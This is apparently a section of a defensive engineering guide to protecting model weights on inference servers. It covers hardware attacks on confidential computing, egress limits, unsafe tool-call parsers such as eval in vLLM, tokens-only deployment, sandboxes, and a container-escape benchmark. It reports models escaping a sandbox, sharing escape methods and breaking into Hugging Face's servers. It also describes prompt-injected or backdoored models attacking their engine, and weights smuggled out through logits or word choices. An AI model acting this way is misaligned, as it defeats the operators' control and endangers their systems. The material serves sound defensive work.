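De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues published another attack on DDR5 in *DDRop* (September 2026). Their interposer makes the memory discard some writes without notifying the processor, so the virtual machine keeps reading old data. That data still decrypts correctly, and the processor cannot check whether it is current. On TDX, they used this to switch a protected machine into debug mode and to forge attestation reports. The device takes minutes to install and works at the memory's full speed. The attacker also needs control of the server's software (The Hacker News, *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing*, 2026).

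Intel and AMD responded to TEE.fail by saying that their products aren't meant to defend against physical attacks of this kind. Intel can't repair the encryption with a microcode update, AMD planned no firmware updates, and a real fix needs new hardware. An older Intel design for consumer processors did vary the encryption with every write, but Intel discontinued it, partly because it was slow.

These replies agree with the designs' stated assumptions, which are odd for a customer who distrusts a cloud company. According to *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), the design is meant to protect against whoever runs the hypervisor, but it relies on whoever houses the machine not to tamper with it physically. In a cloud, both are usually the same company. Confidential computing is therefore a good defence against an intruder who has taken over the host remotely, or an administrator with no access to the machine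 room. Its protection against the company itself depends partly on the company's honesty and physical security.

Some recent attacks need no physical access, which makes them more worrying for someone who rents a machine.

| Attack | What the attacker needs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (2025) | an interposer | secrets from protected memory |
| TEE.fail (2025) | an interposer | attestation keys, forged reports |
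| DDRop (2026) | an interposer and control of the host | old data in protected memory; forged reports on TDX |
| Mior (2026) | control of the host | access to SEV-SNP memory, forged reports |
| SKYFALL | privileged software on the host | data from SEV-SNP machines |
| MilanLaunchy and BadFuse (2026) | software access to an AMD EPYC Milan processor | the secret behind its attestation keys |

*Mior* (2026) describes how a malicious host can redirect memory traffic from AMD's security processor to a device the attacker controls. The security processor then fails to set up the memory protections but doesn't detect the failure. *SKYFALL* (CVE-2026-40671) takes data that a protected machine has left in the processor's cache. Operators can install AMD's updates for these flaws and have the verifier reject older firmware. But the firmware check is of little use on Milan processors, an older EPYC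 generation, if the attacker has used the method in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) to extract the secret from which the processor derives its signing keys.

The key server can reduce the danger from forged reports by accepting only specific listed machines, in buildings the model's owner has reason to trust. A signing key stolen from any other machine is then useless. Checking which machine is answering also matters for users' connections. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that an attacker can divert a connection so the client verifies a genuine server but encrypts its data for a compromised one. Researchers tried seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this.

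### Scattering weights across GPU memory

The interposers above attack the processor's main memory, but the weights are in the GPU's own memory most of the time. Asad and Grunseid write that confidential computing encrypts the weights there too, but they tested only its speed, not its protection. *CloakLM* states more specifically that the GPU blocks unauthorized access but stores the weights unencrypted, because encrypting them would slow every calculation. An operator should assume that *CloakLM* is right and that anyone who can read the memory chips directly can read the weights.

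CloakLM, a research system from June 2026, tries to make such a copy useless. The usual orderly layout of the weights lets a thief work out where each layer begins. CloakLM disturbs it in three ways:

- It loads the layers in random order.
- It moves the weights to randomly chosen 2 MB pages of GPU memory, and can repeat this while the engine runs.
- It fills the connection between processor and GPU with meaningless traffic, which slows down anyone copying data over it.

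The GPU's page table keeps track of where each page has gone, so the engine works as before.

In tests with ordinary vLLM, the researchers copied the GPU's memory and rebuilt up to 11 GB of a Llama model in about eight hours. They did this by trying different orders of the memory segments until the model gave a known correct answer. With CloakLM, they couldn't rebuild even 64 MB in the same time. A model of that size fills 32 pages, which can stand in

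32! ≈ 2.6 × 10³⁵

different orders.

That number makes the defence look stronger than it probably is. A patient thief would look for pages whose numbers fit together instead of trying orders blindly. If the private model is a fine-tuned version of a public one, most of its pages should closely resemble pages of the public model, and the thief could match them up. The researchers didn't test such attacks, and they describe their aim as making theft harder, not as keeping the weights secret.

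CloakLM adds little overhead. Loading took 9.1 seconds longer for a model with 8 billion parameters and 35.5 seconds longer for one with 30 billion. Moving the pages took about 1.5 seconds per GPU, and doing so once every 1,000 to 1,500 steps had no noticeable effect on speed. The tests used at most two L40S GPUs, so the figures may differ for the eight GPUs in the example. The meaningless traffic raised the time to copy 48 GB from 45 seconds to more than eight minutes, which would hardly discourage someone who already has access. With confidential computing on, that traffic would probably also compete with useful data for the single processor core that encrypts each GPU's transfers, so an operator might leave it out.

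CloakLM doesn't protect the weights from an attacker who controls the engine, because an intruder in the GPU worker can find each weight through the same page table the engine uses. CloakLM excludes this attacker from its threat model and trusts the host's operating system and hypervisor. It defends against someone who reads the hardware from outside, such as a technician with a probe or someone using a neighbouring machine on the same network. An operator worried about these attackers could use CloakLM alongside confidential computing, but most operators should fix the engine's exposure first.

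### Limiting what can leave

An intruder in the engine can read the weights despite all these measures, but still has to get them out. A large model takes up hundreds of gigabytes, so it can't leave in a single message as a password or customer list can, and an egress limit can delay its theft considerably.

For a model of 1 terabyte, which is 8 × 10¹² bits, the time at 1 gigabit per second is

8 × 10¹² ÷ 10⁹ = 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours.

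At 10 megabits per second it is

8 × 10¹² ÷ 10⁷ = 800,000 seconds, or about 9.3 days.

The first theft could finish before staff arrive for work, while the second gives the operator more than a week to notice it if someone is monitoring.

A thief doesn't need an exact copy, so compressing the weights can shorten these times. Rounding two-byte weights to four bits cuts their size to a quarter, usually with a modest loss of quality. Asad and Grunseid's 229-billion-parameter model already ran in a four-bit format. The table compares the 1-terabyte model with the 140 GB model from earlier sections. Its last column assumes the thief uses only 1% of a 10-megabit limit to avoid attention.

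| Data to send | 1 gigabit/s | 10 megabits/s | 100 kilobits/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 TB | 2.2 hours | 9.3 days | 2.5 years |
| the same model at a quarter of the size | 33 minutes | 2.3 days | 231 days |
| 140 GB | 19 minutes | 1.3 days | 130 days |
| the same model at a quarter of the size | 5 minutes | 7.8 hours | 32 days |

A bandwidth limit that protects a very large model may do little for a small one. At 10 megabits per second, an attacker could compress the 140 GB model and copy it out overnight.

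An intruder who controls many machines can get around a limit that applies to each machine separately. If 100 machines may each send 10 megabits per second, together they can send 1 gigabit per second, which again is enough to carry out the terabyte in 2.2 hours. The operator therefore needs a limit on the total traffic leaving the network, including backups, logs and monitoring data. Even a single connection limited to 10 megabits per second can carry 3.2 terabytes in 30 days, so the operator should also cap the amount of data sent per day or month, with an alarm set well below the cap.

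A tight limit must leave room for the service's normal output. Plain text needs little room, but detailed output such as logits needs far more, as the next section explains. The operator can measure normal traffic for a few weeks and set the limit slightly above its peak.

The example installation could enforce the egress limit at the host's end of the vsock channel or, better, on a separate network device. This is harder for a customer who rents the machine, because the cloud company controls both the host and the network device. Egress limits therefore suit operators who own their hardware, while confidential computing is most useful on hardware that someone else owns.

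### What laboratories have published

AI companies have published few details about how they protect their weights. When Anthropic activated its stricter "ASL-3" protections in May 2025, one of more than 100 security measures was "preliminary egress bandwidth controls", which limit how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights. Anthropic reasoned that large weights take time to send, and that unusual traffic gives security staff a chance to block the transfer. It expected to lower the limits gradually until a thief would be unlikely to finish copying the weights before being detected. It didn't publish the limits, so outsiders can't work out how many days they would delay a theft.

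Other published designs focus on protecting users' data. Cohere's *Security Model* describes a service that runs in a confidential virtual machine with an attested NVIDIA GPU. The stated goal is to prevent anyone, including Cohere, from reading customers' prompts and replies during processing. The same hardware could also protect weights, but this would require a key server and a policy that the model owner controls.

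RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) defines five security levels by the attackers each should withstand. The top two, SL4 and SL5, are meant to protect models with dangerous capabilities from attackers up to the most capable states. As Pattern Labs and Anthropic summarize it, RAND strongly recommends confidential computing at these levels where it is available. The hardware must resist physical attacks, the key must be created inside the protected machine and stay there, and the code there must be audited and signed. After TEE.fail and DDRop, current Intel and AMD processors don't meet the hardware requirement without strong physical security around them. An ordinary vLLM image, with millions of lines of code from many sources, would also be very hard to audit.

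### A secret that fits in one message

Encrypting the weights creates a weakness that an egress limit can't address. The model key is typically only 32 bytes, so an intruder in the engine who finds it in memory can send it out in a single reply. Anyone with a copy of the encrypted files can then use the key to decrypt the whole model. The host's owner always has a copy, and someone who broke into the storage system months earlier may have one too.

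The operator should therefore keep the key away from the engine. A small loader inside the protected machine can fetch the key, decrypt the files into memory that the engine can read, erase the key and exit before the first request arrives. The engine's account must not be able to fetch another copy from the key server. The encrypted files also need access controls and an egress limit of their own, even though they are unreadable without the key.

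## Treating the model's output as untrusted input

The text a model generates can also give an attacker a way into the engine. The engine detokenizes the text, searches it for markers and parses any tool calls, and a bug in any of these steps can do harm before the text reaches the harness and its policy checks.

Radway and colleagues found in vLLM's source code that the main thread of its API server detokenizes the model's output. In llama.cpp, the thread that runs the model also detokenizes, in the same process as the weights. They point out that a service can do without a document database or a code sandbox, but not without an engine. A model's output therefore always reaches the engine's code, even if the model has no tools.

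Tool calls are hard to parse mainly because models write them in different formats. NVIDIA's *Tool Call Parsing (Dynamo)* lists 18 parsers, plus an alias and a fallback, for Dynamo, its software for running engines such as vLLM and SGLang. Some models write JSON between markers, others write XML, and Llama 4 writes Python lists. Gemma 4 uses its own grammar, and DeepSeek's models have needed four parsers since version 3. Each new format requires new code, which developers often write in a hurry because users want to run a model as soon as it comes out.

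*LLMs could control their host machines by exploiting inference engines* (Kane, 2026) describes a harmless mistake in vLLM. A user was discussing how the model MiniMax-M3 reasons, and the model quoted the marker that opens a reasoning block. vLLM treated the quotation as a real marker and moved the rest of the reply into the reasoning. The same mistake with a tool-call marker could turn a quoted example into a real tool call.

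### CVE-2025-9141: a parser that ran Python

Python's `eval()` function runs text as Python code. Programmers sometimes use it to turn text such as "[1, 2, 3]" into a list, because the text is valid Python. But if the text contains a function call, `eval()` runs that too.

On July 22, 2025, GitHub contributor ranpox (2025) proposed a tool-call parser for Qwen3-Coder, a programming model. The model writes each argument as plain text inside XML, and the parser converted it to the type given in the tool's definition, such as a whole number. If the definition gave no type, or one the parser didn't recognize, it could pass the model's text to `eval()`.

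Google's automated reviewer, Gemini Code Assist, marked this as a critical vulnerability because users can influence a model's output. According to its review, the parser would work without `eval()` because it could return the argument as ordinary text. A maintainer (vLLM's lead maintainer, according to Kane) merged the code the same day, with seven of nine automatic checks passed, and explained that this was "to unblock model usage".

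The flaw was present in versions 0.10.0 and 0.10.1, and version 0.10.1.1 fixed it. CIRCL's *GHSA-79J6-G2M3-JGFW* (2025) dates the advisory to August 21, about a month after the merge. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2014* (2026), a later copy of the advisory, gives three conditions for reaching the flaw:

1. The operator had turned on automatic tool calls.
2. The operator had selected the `qwen3_coder` parser.
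3. The argument's type was undefined or unrecognized.

An attacker who got the model to write suitable text could run code with the engine's privileges, which in a standard installation include reading the weight files.

Accounts differ on the third condition. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-9141* mentions "complex data types", and Kane writes that the parser evaluated almost every argument. The advisory is more specific and comes from vLLM's own developers, so it is probably more reliable. The difference hardly matters to operators because they need the same upgrade either way.

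Red Hat rated the flaw "Important" rather than "Critical" because the attacker needed a valid login. That reasoning fits a chat service, but an agent also reads web pages and documents written by people who don't need an account. The login requirement doesn't protect against one of them planting instructions that the model follows.

Upgrading vLLM doesn't fix copies of the parser stored elsewhere. A model repository on Hugging Face has a copy, stored in August 2025, that still contains the call to `eval()`. vLLM can load a parser from a separate file if the operator names it, so parser files need the same review as any other code from a model repository.

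A year after vLLM's advisory, the same kind of flaw was disclosed in Xinference, another model server. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-61539* (2026) describes how Xinference ran `eval()` on tool calls from Llama 3. Anyone who could send the server a prompt could exploit the flaw without logging in. The flaw received the maximum severity score of 10 and was fixed in version 2.7.0.

### Slow parsers and grammar engines

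A parser can also stop an engine without running any hostile code. Many parsers use *regular expressions*, patterns that describe the text to look for. If a pattern is badly designed, text that almost matches it can make the parser try an enormous number of ways to divide the text.

OSV's *GHSA-w6q7-j642-7c25* (2025) gives timings for such a pattern in vLLM's parser for Python-style tool calls:

| Length of the text | Time to search it |
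|---|---|
| 54 characters | 0.025 seconds |
| 70 characters | 0.52 seconds |
| 86 characters | 13.3 seconds |
| 102 characters | 319 seconds |

Each additional 16 characters made the search 20 to 26 times slower, so 118 characters would take about two hours. The stuck request could also keep its KV cache in GPU memory, leaving less for other users. vLLM 0.9.0 reduced the growth from exponential to quadratic, so doubling the length now makes the search four times slower. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-71379* (2026) lists other slow patterns in versions before 0.9.0, including one in the parser for Phi-4-mini.

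Grammar engines, which force the output into a format such as JSON, have had similar problems. The client can supply a regular expression that the output must match, which the engine must first compile. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-55574* (2026) describes how a hostile expression could block vLLM's service. A month later, OSV's *CVE-2026-73556* (2026) described a "missed sibling" of this flaw. vLLM had a function that limits compilation time, but lm-format-enforcer, one of its optional grammar engines, didn't use it. Version 0.26.0 fixed this.

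Input that vLLM failed to check could also crash its workers, after which requests from all users failed, according to OSV's *GHSA-vrq3-r879-7m65* (2025).

These flaws don't expose the weights. The model can't trigger the ones in the grammar engine as long as only the harness writes the expressions, but its output can trigger the slow parsers. An operator can run each parser in its own process and have another program stop it after a few seconds.

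### Output that returns as input

An agent's harness sends each reply and tool result back to the engine with the next prompt, so the model writes part of the engine's input. Radway and colleagues note that the model can therefore reach flaws in the tokenizer as well as in the output parser.

CVE-2025-52566 was a flaw in llama.cpp's tokenizer that specially prepared text could exploit, whether the text came from a user, a document or the model itself. The tokenizer mixed signed and unsigned numbers when it checked whether the tokens would fit in the memory set aside for them, so it could write past the end of that memory. By default, the tokenizer runs in the same process that holds the weights. Build b5721 fixed the flaw in June 2025.

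Text that triggers a flaw can also outlast the conversation. Kane warns that it could remain in a file, a file name or a web address until another agent reads it, perhaps just by listing a folder. Limits on length and format should therefore apply to the whole conversation, including tool results, not just to what the user types.

### How likely is a model to attack its engine?

The easiest route is prompt injection. An attacker finds a flaw in the engine, writes text that leads the model to produce output that triggers the flaw, and puts that text where the model will read it. The model doesn't have to be malicious or know anything about the engine, because it only has to follow instructions or copy text. The author of a model file can attack even more directly, by training the model to produce such output when its input contains a certain phrase.

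A model acting on its own would need to find a flaw and have a reason to use it. Kane thinks this is "somewhat likely" but is unsure, and expects finding the flaw to be harder than exploiting it. A model that works on vLLM's source code might come across a flaw.

Models have already attacked other software without being told to. Radway and colleagues describe an incident at OpenAI that began with a model solving formulas in spreadsheets that linked to documents its sandbox blocked. The model looked for a way out and found flaws in a package server, which other models then used to share what they had learned about escaping. Some of them reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's servers during a security test.

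In September 2026, Radway and colleagues at Harvard demonstrated that a model could take over its engine through its output and that the attack could continue to the machine running the engine. They also cite a finding that frontier models act in misaligned ways about 8% to 14% of the time across a wide range of tasks, often by getting around restrictions. This is not an estimate of how often models would attack an engine, since an attack would also require a suitable flaw in the engine.

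Prompt injection seems a greater risk than a malicious model for most operators today, because it works with an ordinary model and a published flaw. The defences are much the same for both.

Some people doubt that parser flaws matter much, because a model with broad permissions wouldn't need to exploit one. If a company lets a model run its experiments, write its software and manage its security, the model may be able to reach the weights through its own account. Kane raises the related concern that models increasingly modify the engines that run them, so a hostile model could plant a backdoor.

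This is a good reason to limit permissions but a weak reason to neglect parsers. The agent in the example installation can only run Python in a sandbox, so a parser flaw might be its most direct way to reach the weights. An operator can also list a model's permissions, log their use and withdraw them. That list won't include an unknown flaw in the engine, which even a model with no permissions may be able to exploit.

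### Making parsers safer

A parser should only build data. It can read JSON with a standard library, or use Python's `ast.literal_eval`, which accepts values such as numbers, strings and lists but not function calls. Very long or deeply nested text can still exhaust memory or crash this function, so the parser should limit the size first. If an argument doesn't fit its declared type, the parser can return it as plain text or reject the call.

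Developers can have their build system reject any use of `eval()`, `exec()` or pickle on model output. The history of CVE-2025-9141 suggests that a warning isn't enough and that maintainers should not be able to skip the rule when a popular new model comes out. Operators can also search the engine's code when they build its image. The search should cover the whole program, because Xinference had one of its unsafe calls in a general utility file. It will also find many harmless lines, because PyTorch has an unrelated `eval()` method that prepares a model for use.

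Rewriting a parser in a memory-safe language such as Rust prevents errors like the one in llama.cpp's tokenizer. But Python's memory safety didn't protect vLLM or Xinference from `eval()`. For slow patterns, the remedy is a regular-expression library such as Google's RE2, whose search time grows linearly with the length of the text.

*Fuzzing* means running a program on many random or altered inputs to find failures. Parsers suit it well because they take text and return data, so the tests need neither a GPU nor a model. Developers can start with real replies, then cut them off, repeat markers or nest one tool call inside another. A test should fail if the parser crashes, takes more than a second, opens a file or starts another program. It should also fail if the parser finds different tool calls when the same text arrives in small pieces instead of all at once.

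| Measure | `eval()` in a parser | Slow pattern | Tokenizer overflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| parser that only builds data | prevents it | no effect | no effect |
| memory-safe language | no effect | no effect | prevents it |
| linear-time pattern library | no effect | prevents it | no effect |
| fuzzing | finds it if the test detects running code | likely to find it | may find it |
| parsing and tokenizing on a machine without weights | keeps the attacker from the weights | keeps the engine running | keeps the attacker from the weights |

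Dynamo can also use a grammar engine to force tool calls into the format its parser expects. This should reduce malformed calls, but the model can still write almost anything inside a text argument. Dynamo must also then rely on the grammar engine, which may have its own flaws.

### Moving the parser off the weight host

Any parser may have flaws, so the most dependable protection is to run it on a machine that doesn't hold the weights. vLLM already allows this, since a front end without a GPU can handle the text, as the first section described. NickLucche (2025), a vLLM developer, introduced vLLM's *tokens-only* mode as the first step of a plan to split the engine into separate services. The stated reasons for the split concern flexible deployment, but it is also useful for security.

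An operator starts the engine with the `--tokens-only` option, which is off by default according to Red Hat's documentation. The engine then handles only token numbers. A second command, `vllm launch render`, starts the front end as a separate text server, as vLLM's documentation explains. A request then takes three steps:

1. *Render:* The harness sends the messages to the text server, which applies the chat template and returns token numbers.
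2. *Generate:* The harness sends these numbers to the engine, which returns new ones.
3. *Derender:* The harness sends the new numbers and the original request to the text server. The text server detokenizes, separates reasoning from reply, parses tool calls and returns an ordinary chat response.

The harness makes all three calls, so the text server and the engine never have to connect to each other, and the operator can put them on networks with no route between them. An attacker who exploited a flaw like CVE-2025-9141 in the text server would gain a machine with the tokenizer, the chat template and users' text, but no weights.

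This only works if the text server has no weights. Its command takes a model name, as the normal server's does, so the operator should give it a folder with the configuration, tokenizer and chat template but not the weight files, and test that it starts.

vLLM's generation interface returns tokens by default, but its two other output modes, "text" and "derender", do some of the text processing on the engine. The proxy in front of the engine should therefore allow only the "tokens" mode. It should accept only lists of valid token IDs and a few sampling settings, and it should keep blocking the control endpoints.

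The text server needs the same parser settings and chat template as a normal server for the model. If they don't match, vLLM reports no error but may divide the output differently, for example by showing reasoning as part of the reply. An operator can check for this by sending the same test conversations through both setups and comparing the results.

Streaming is the main cost, because the harness has to resend the whole prompt with every new piece of output when the text server parses tool calls or reasoning. For the 100,000-token prompt and 1,000-token reply from the first section, with one token in each piece, this comes to

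1,000 × 100,000 = 100 million token numbers.

At about seven bytes each in JSON, that is 700 MB of traffic for a reply of a few kilobytes. Because the text server also replays earlier output, the total work for some parsers grows with the cube of the reply's length. Without streaming, a single call is enough. Working without streaming suits the example installation, because a harness can't carry out a tool call until the call is complete.

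An attacker who takes over the text server can still read the conversations that pass through it. The attacker can also change replies and invent tool calls, so the harness has to check every tool call before acting on it. Since the text server needs no GPU, an operator could afford a separate one for each group of users, which would limit how many conversations a break-in exposes.

### Cutting at tokens or at logits

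In tokens-only mode, the engine still handles sampling and runs the grammar engine. An operator could in principle move both tasks to the other machine too, by having the weight host send out logits instead of tokens. A flaw in the grammar engine would then no longer threaten the weights directly. But logits are far larger than tokens, so the weight host would need a much higher-bandwidth connection, which a thief could also use to take the weights.

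Llama 3's vocabulary has 128,256 entries. If each logit takes two bytes and the service generates 10,000 tokens per second for all its users together, the logits need

128,256 × 2 × 10,000 ≈ 2.6 billion bytes per second,

or 2.6 gigabytes. A token number only identifies one of 128,256 possibilities, which takes log₂(128,256) ≈ 17 bits. The tokens therefore carry at most

10,000 × 17 ÷ 8 ≈ 21,000 bytes per second,

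or 21 kilobytes. The logits need about 120,000 times as much.

These figures are upper bounds on what an intruder in the engine could send out through each connection. They assume the intruder uses all of the output for stolen weights. The table gives the resulting minimum times to send out the two models from the previous section, with and without compression to a quarter of their size.

| Data to send | As logits | As tokens |
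|---|---|---|
| 1 TB | 6.5 minutes | 546 days |
| the same model at a quarter of the size | 1.6 minutes | 136 days |
| 140 GB | 55 seconds | 76 days |
| the same model at a quarter of the size | 14 seconds | 19 days |

A real intruder would have to steal data more slowly, because users would notice if every reply turned into nonsense. Changing only the last bit of each logit would rarely affect the replies, yet it would still carry 160 megabytes per second, or a terabyte in 1.7 hours. With tokens instead of logits, the intruder could hide data in the choice between words that fit about equally well. At one hidden bit per token, a terabyte would take about 25 years, and even the compressed 140 GB model would take almost a year.

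Cutting at tokens is therefore the better choice for an operator whose main concern is the weights. It also avoids making the engine wait for each token to come back from another machine before it can continue that reply. The operator can deal with grammar flaws by turning the feature off or accepting only grammars that the harness has written in advance.

The limit of 21 kilobytes per second holds only if nothing except tokens can pass. A JSON response can also carry data in extra fields, unusual spacing and numbers outside the vocabulary. A small program outside the engine should read each response, check that every number is a valid token and write a new message containing only those numbers and the reason the reply ended. It should also enforce the egress limit, which can now be close to the service's normal token rate.

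Clients can also ask vLLM for *log probabilities*, which show the probability the model assigned to each candidate token. Returning them puts part of the logits back into the output. Each candidate takes six bytes, four for the token number and two for its score. With 20 candidates per token, generating 10,000 tokens per second produces 1.2 megabytes of this data per second. At that rate, a terabyte could leave in less than ten days. The proxy should therefore refuse these requests unless the service needs them.

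## Running model-written code away from the engine

The example installation's sandbox runs Python written by the model, so an attacker who controls the model's output can run code there without exploiting a flaw. The operator's protection therefore depends on where the code runs and what it can reach from there.

### One tool call, step by step

Suppose a user uploads a spreadsheet of sales and asks for the monthly totals. The model decides to calculate them in Python and writes a tool call. The harness receives the parsed call and works through these steps:

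| Step | Check | Credentials in use |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Read the call | the harness offered this tool, and the arguments fit its definition | none |
| 2. Apply the policy | this user may run code, and the code isn't too long | the user's identity |
| 3. Create a sandbox and copy in the spreadsheet | the sandbox service limits memory, time and network access | the harness's key for the sandbox service |
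| 4. Run the code | the sandbox and its firewall enforce those limits | none |
| 5. Collect the output | the harness limits its size and accepts only text and expected files | the harness's key for the sandbox service |
| 6. Destroy the sandbox | the service confirms that nothing remains | the harness's key for the sandbox service |
| 7. Send the result to the engine with the next prompt | the proxy in front of the engine checks the request | the harness's key for the engine |

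The LiteLLM gateway can do much the same for its clients. According to LiteLLM's *Swap OpenAI Code Interpreter for E2B/OpenSandbox*, the gateway intercepts the tool call, creates a sandbox, runs the code, returns the result to the model and removes the sandbox.

Without the check in step 1, a harness may run any function the model names. *The unauthorized tool call problem* (2026) demonstrates the danger with claudette, a Python library that normally limits the model to the tools in its specification. With this check off, a chat message told the model it could use `read_secret`, and the model then listed it among its tools, alongside the web reader it already had.

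Model-written code should run without any credentials. If a tool has to log in somewhere, for example to a code repository, the harness or a tool server should make that request outside the sandbox, using the rights of the user who asked. If it used its own broader rights, one user could get it to fetch another user's files.

The output in step 5 is as untrustworthy as the code that produced it, so the harness should never unpickle a returned file. The output may also contain text from the spreadsheet, whose author could have planted instructions for the model.

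OpenAI's hosted containers are one example of the limits in step 3. A developer chooses 1, 4, 16 or 64 GB of memory and sets how many minutes an idle container is kept. Network access is either off or restricted to a list of domains.

### What the sandbox should not have

The code sandbox should have no GPU, no weights, no key for the engine and no network route to it. Only the harness connects to both the sandbox and the engine. If code in the sandbox needs to query the model, the harness relays the query. As explained earlier, the sandbox should also run on a different machine from the engine.

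A sandbox with internet access can still give an intruder in the engine a way to steal the weights. The intruder can disguise stolen data as Python code in a tool call, and the harness will deliver it to the sandbox. From there, the data can leave over the internet without passing through the gateway. A tokens-only connection keeps this slow, but the 32-byte key to an encrypted model fits in a single call. Code that only adds up sales figures can run in a sandbox with no network access.

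### vLLM's demo tools

vLLM can carry out tool calls itself, which removes this separation. vLLM's *GPT OSS*, a guide to serving OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, explains that two of the engine's endpoints handle tools differently. `/v1/chat/completions` never runs a tool. `/v1/responses` can browse the web or run Python while the model is still reasoning, then return the final answer. The engine's front end then does the harness's job too.

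The operator has to turn on the demo tools with `--tool-server demo`. The Python tool then runs the model's code in a Docker container, but vLLM's security guide warns that this container has no network isolation by default. It uses the host's ordinary Docker network settings, so the code may be able to reach:

- other machines on the local network and the operator's internal services
- the cloud metadata service, which may supply credentials for the operator's storage
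- PyTorch's internal ports, which have no login
- the engine's control endpoints, which need no key.

Access to the metadata service could be the most damaging. If the machine's cloud account is allowed to read the storage that holds the model files, the code can download the weights without exploiting any flaw.

The front end also needs permission to start Docker containers. On a standard Docker installation, a program with that permission can start a privileged container and take over the host, so a flaw in vLLM's API server would be much more serious. OpenClaw, an open-source agent program, warns operators not to give its sandboxes access to Docker's control socket, and the same advice makes sense for an engine. OpenClaw's Docker sandboxes also have no network access by default, which is safer than vLLM's default.

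The setting `PYTHON_EXECUTION_BACKEND=dangerously_use_uv` runs the model's code on the same machine without the container. In a standard installation, that code can probably open the weight files. SGLang offers the same option under the value `UV`, with a note to use it with care.

vLLM's developers say that the default tools are only for demonstrations, and they suggest a custom sandbox for production. vLLM can also connect to separate tool servers through MCP, a common protocol for giving models access to tools. This moves the code to another machine, but the engine then has to open connections of its own, which the hardened configuration forbids. The example installation should leave `--tool-server` unset and let the harness run all tools. An operator who wants only the demo web browser can leave `code_interpreter` out of `VLLM_GPT_OSS_SYSTEM_TOOL_MCP_LABELS`, the list of permitted tools.

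### Sandboxes for short-lived code

gVisor suits model-written code better than it suits an engine, because code without a GPU sends no commands to the host's GPU driver. Firecracker is a program for running small virtual machines. Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape*, write that the largest providers typically use one of these two, while many open-source agents and developers' tools rely on plain Docker.

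Radway and colleagues accept either gVisor or Firecracker as the sandbox in their reference layout, but they add other protections. System-call filters restrict the processes that gVisor or Firecracker itself runs on the host. With gVisor, the sandbox also has a read-only file system for its programs, and no process in it can gain more rights than the process that started it.

Another approach is to run Python inside a WebAssembly runtime, the kind of sandbox that web browsers use. EmbeddedLLM's code interpreter does this and gives the code no direct access to the host's files. The code can make web requests, though, so the operator has to set a policy for outgoing traffic.

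NVIDIA's OpenShell encloses the whole agent, not just the code it writes. All of the agent's traffic has to pass through a proxy, even if a program in the sandbox ignores the proxy settings. *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance* explains that the proxy allows a connection only if the operator has listed the destination, the port and the program that may use it. The proxy always blocks the address of the cloud metadata service.

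The agent reaches its model through a special address, `inference.local`. As NVIDIA's *Inference Routing* describes it, a router outside the sandbox handles each request as follows:

1. It checks that the request matches a permitted path, such as `/v1/chat/completions`, and rejects anything else.
2. It removes any credentials that the sandbox supplied and all headers that aren't on a short list.
3. It adds the real key and replaces the requested model with the one the operator has chosen.
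4. It forwards the request to the engine.

The agent can't leak the engine's key, because the key is never in the sandbox. The list of permitted paths probably matters more for vLLM, since it blocks the control endpoints that need no key. A hostile prompt can still reach the engine through a permitted path, so hiding the engine's address doesn't protect it from flaws in its tokenizer or parsers.

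If the engine runs on the same machine as OpenShell's gateway, NVIDIA advises making the engine listen on 0.0.0.0 (all network interfaces), which lets other machines reach it unless a firewall stops them. OpenShell can check individual web requests against rules, for example to let an agent read from a service but not write to it. By default, it logs violations but still forwards the requests. To block them, the operator must change the mode from `audit` to `enforce`.

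| Sandbox | What separates the code from the host | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Docker | Linux's own restrictions | one wrong setting or Linux flaw may be enough |
| gVisor | a second program that answers system calls | flaws in that program and the host calls it makes |
| Firecracker | a virtual machine | flaws in the hypervisor |
| OpenShell in Docker | a container with extra file, system-call and network rules | the shared operating-system kernel |
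| Python in WebAssembly | the WebAssembly runtime | flaws in the runtime, open web access |

For the example installation, a Firecracker virtual machine or gVisor without a network is the simplest good choice. OpenShell is more useful for agents that must install software and use many services. NVIDIA's *How OpenShell Works* describes it as running inside a Docker container, so an operator who expects hostile code should put that container in a virtual machine.

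### When the code needs a GPU

Some agents train small models or write GPU kernels, so their code needs a GPU. Many others only need answers from a model, which they can get through the harness or `inference.local`. This difference is easy to miss in NVIDIA's promotional page *What sandbox supports GPU passthrough for running local LLM inference privately?* (2026), which presents GPU access and `inference.local` together as the way to run models privately.

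OpenShell's `--gpu` option makes the GPU available inside the sandbox's container. A flaw in the host's GPU driver could then let the model's code bypass the other isolation layers, even though NVIDIA says they all "remain fully enforced". NVIDIA's security guidance also says that nobody has verified whether its GPU plugin for Kubernetes works with user namespaces, which would leave an escaped program with few rights on the host.

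A virtual machine with its own GPU is safer. Kata Containers' *NVIDIA GPU passthrough and Kata QEMU* describes how to set this up in Kata, which runs containers inside virtual machines. A management program on the host prepares the GPU for direct assignment.

In the example installation, the engine occupies all eight GPUs, so model-written code that needs a GPU has to run on another machine. That machine's GPU shouldn't also serve private weights, even at different times, because of the risk of leftover data and Rowhammer. This requires extra hardware, but a smaller GPU will often be enough.

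### How well containers hold

Marchand and colleagues, most of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, tested whether models could break out of faulty containers. They gave each model a command line in a container inside a virtual machine. A file in the virtual machine, outside the container, held a secret string. A model succeeded only if it submitted that string, and even then the virtual machine still confined it.

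The researchers planted a known weakness in each of 18 tasks. Four of the weaknesses were in Kubernetes, eight in container software or its settings, and six in Linux. The prompt told the model to escape but not which weakness to look for. An expert rated the tasks from 1 to 5 by how long a security professional would need.

In the first tests, each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in about half of all attempts. They did well on levels 1 and 2, which a professional could solve in under half an hour, and succeeded in 40% of attempts at level 3. No model solved any task at level 4 or 5. Smaller models did much worse. Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded in 18% of attempts and the open-weight GPT-OSS-120B in 16%. Many attempts cost about a dollar.

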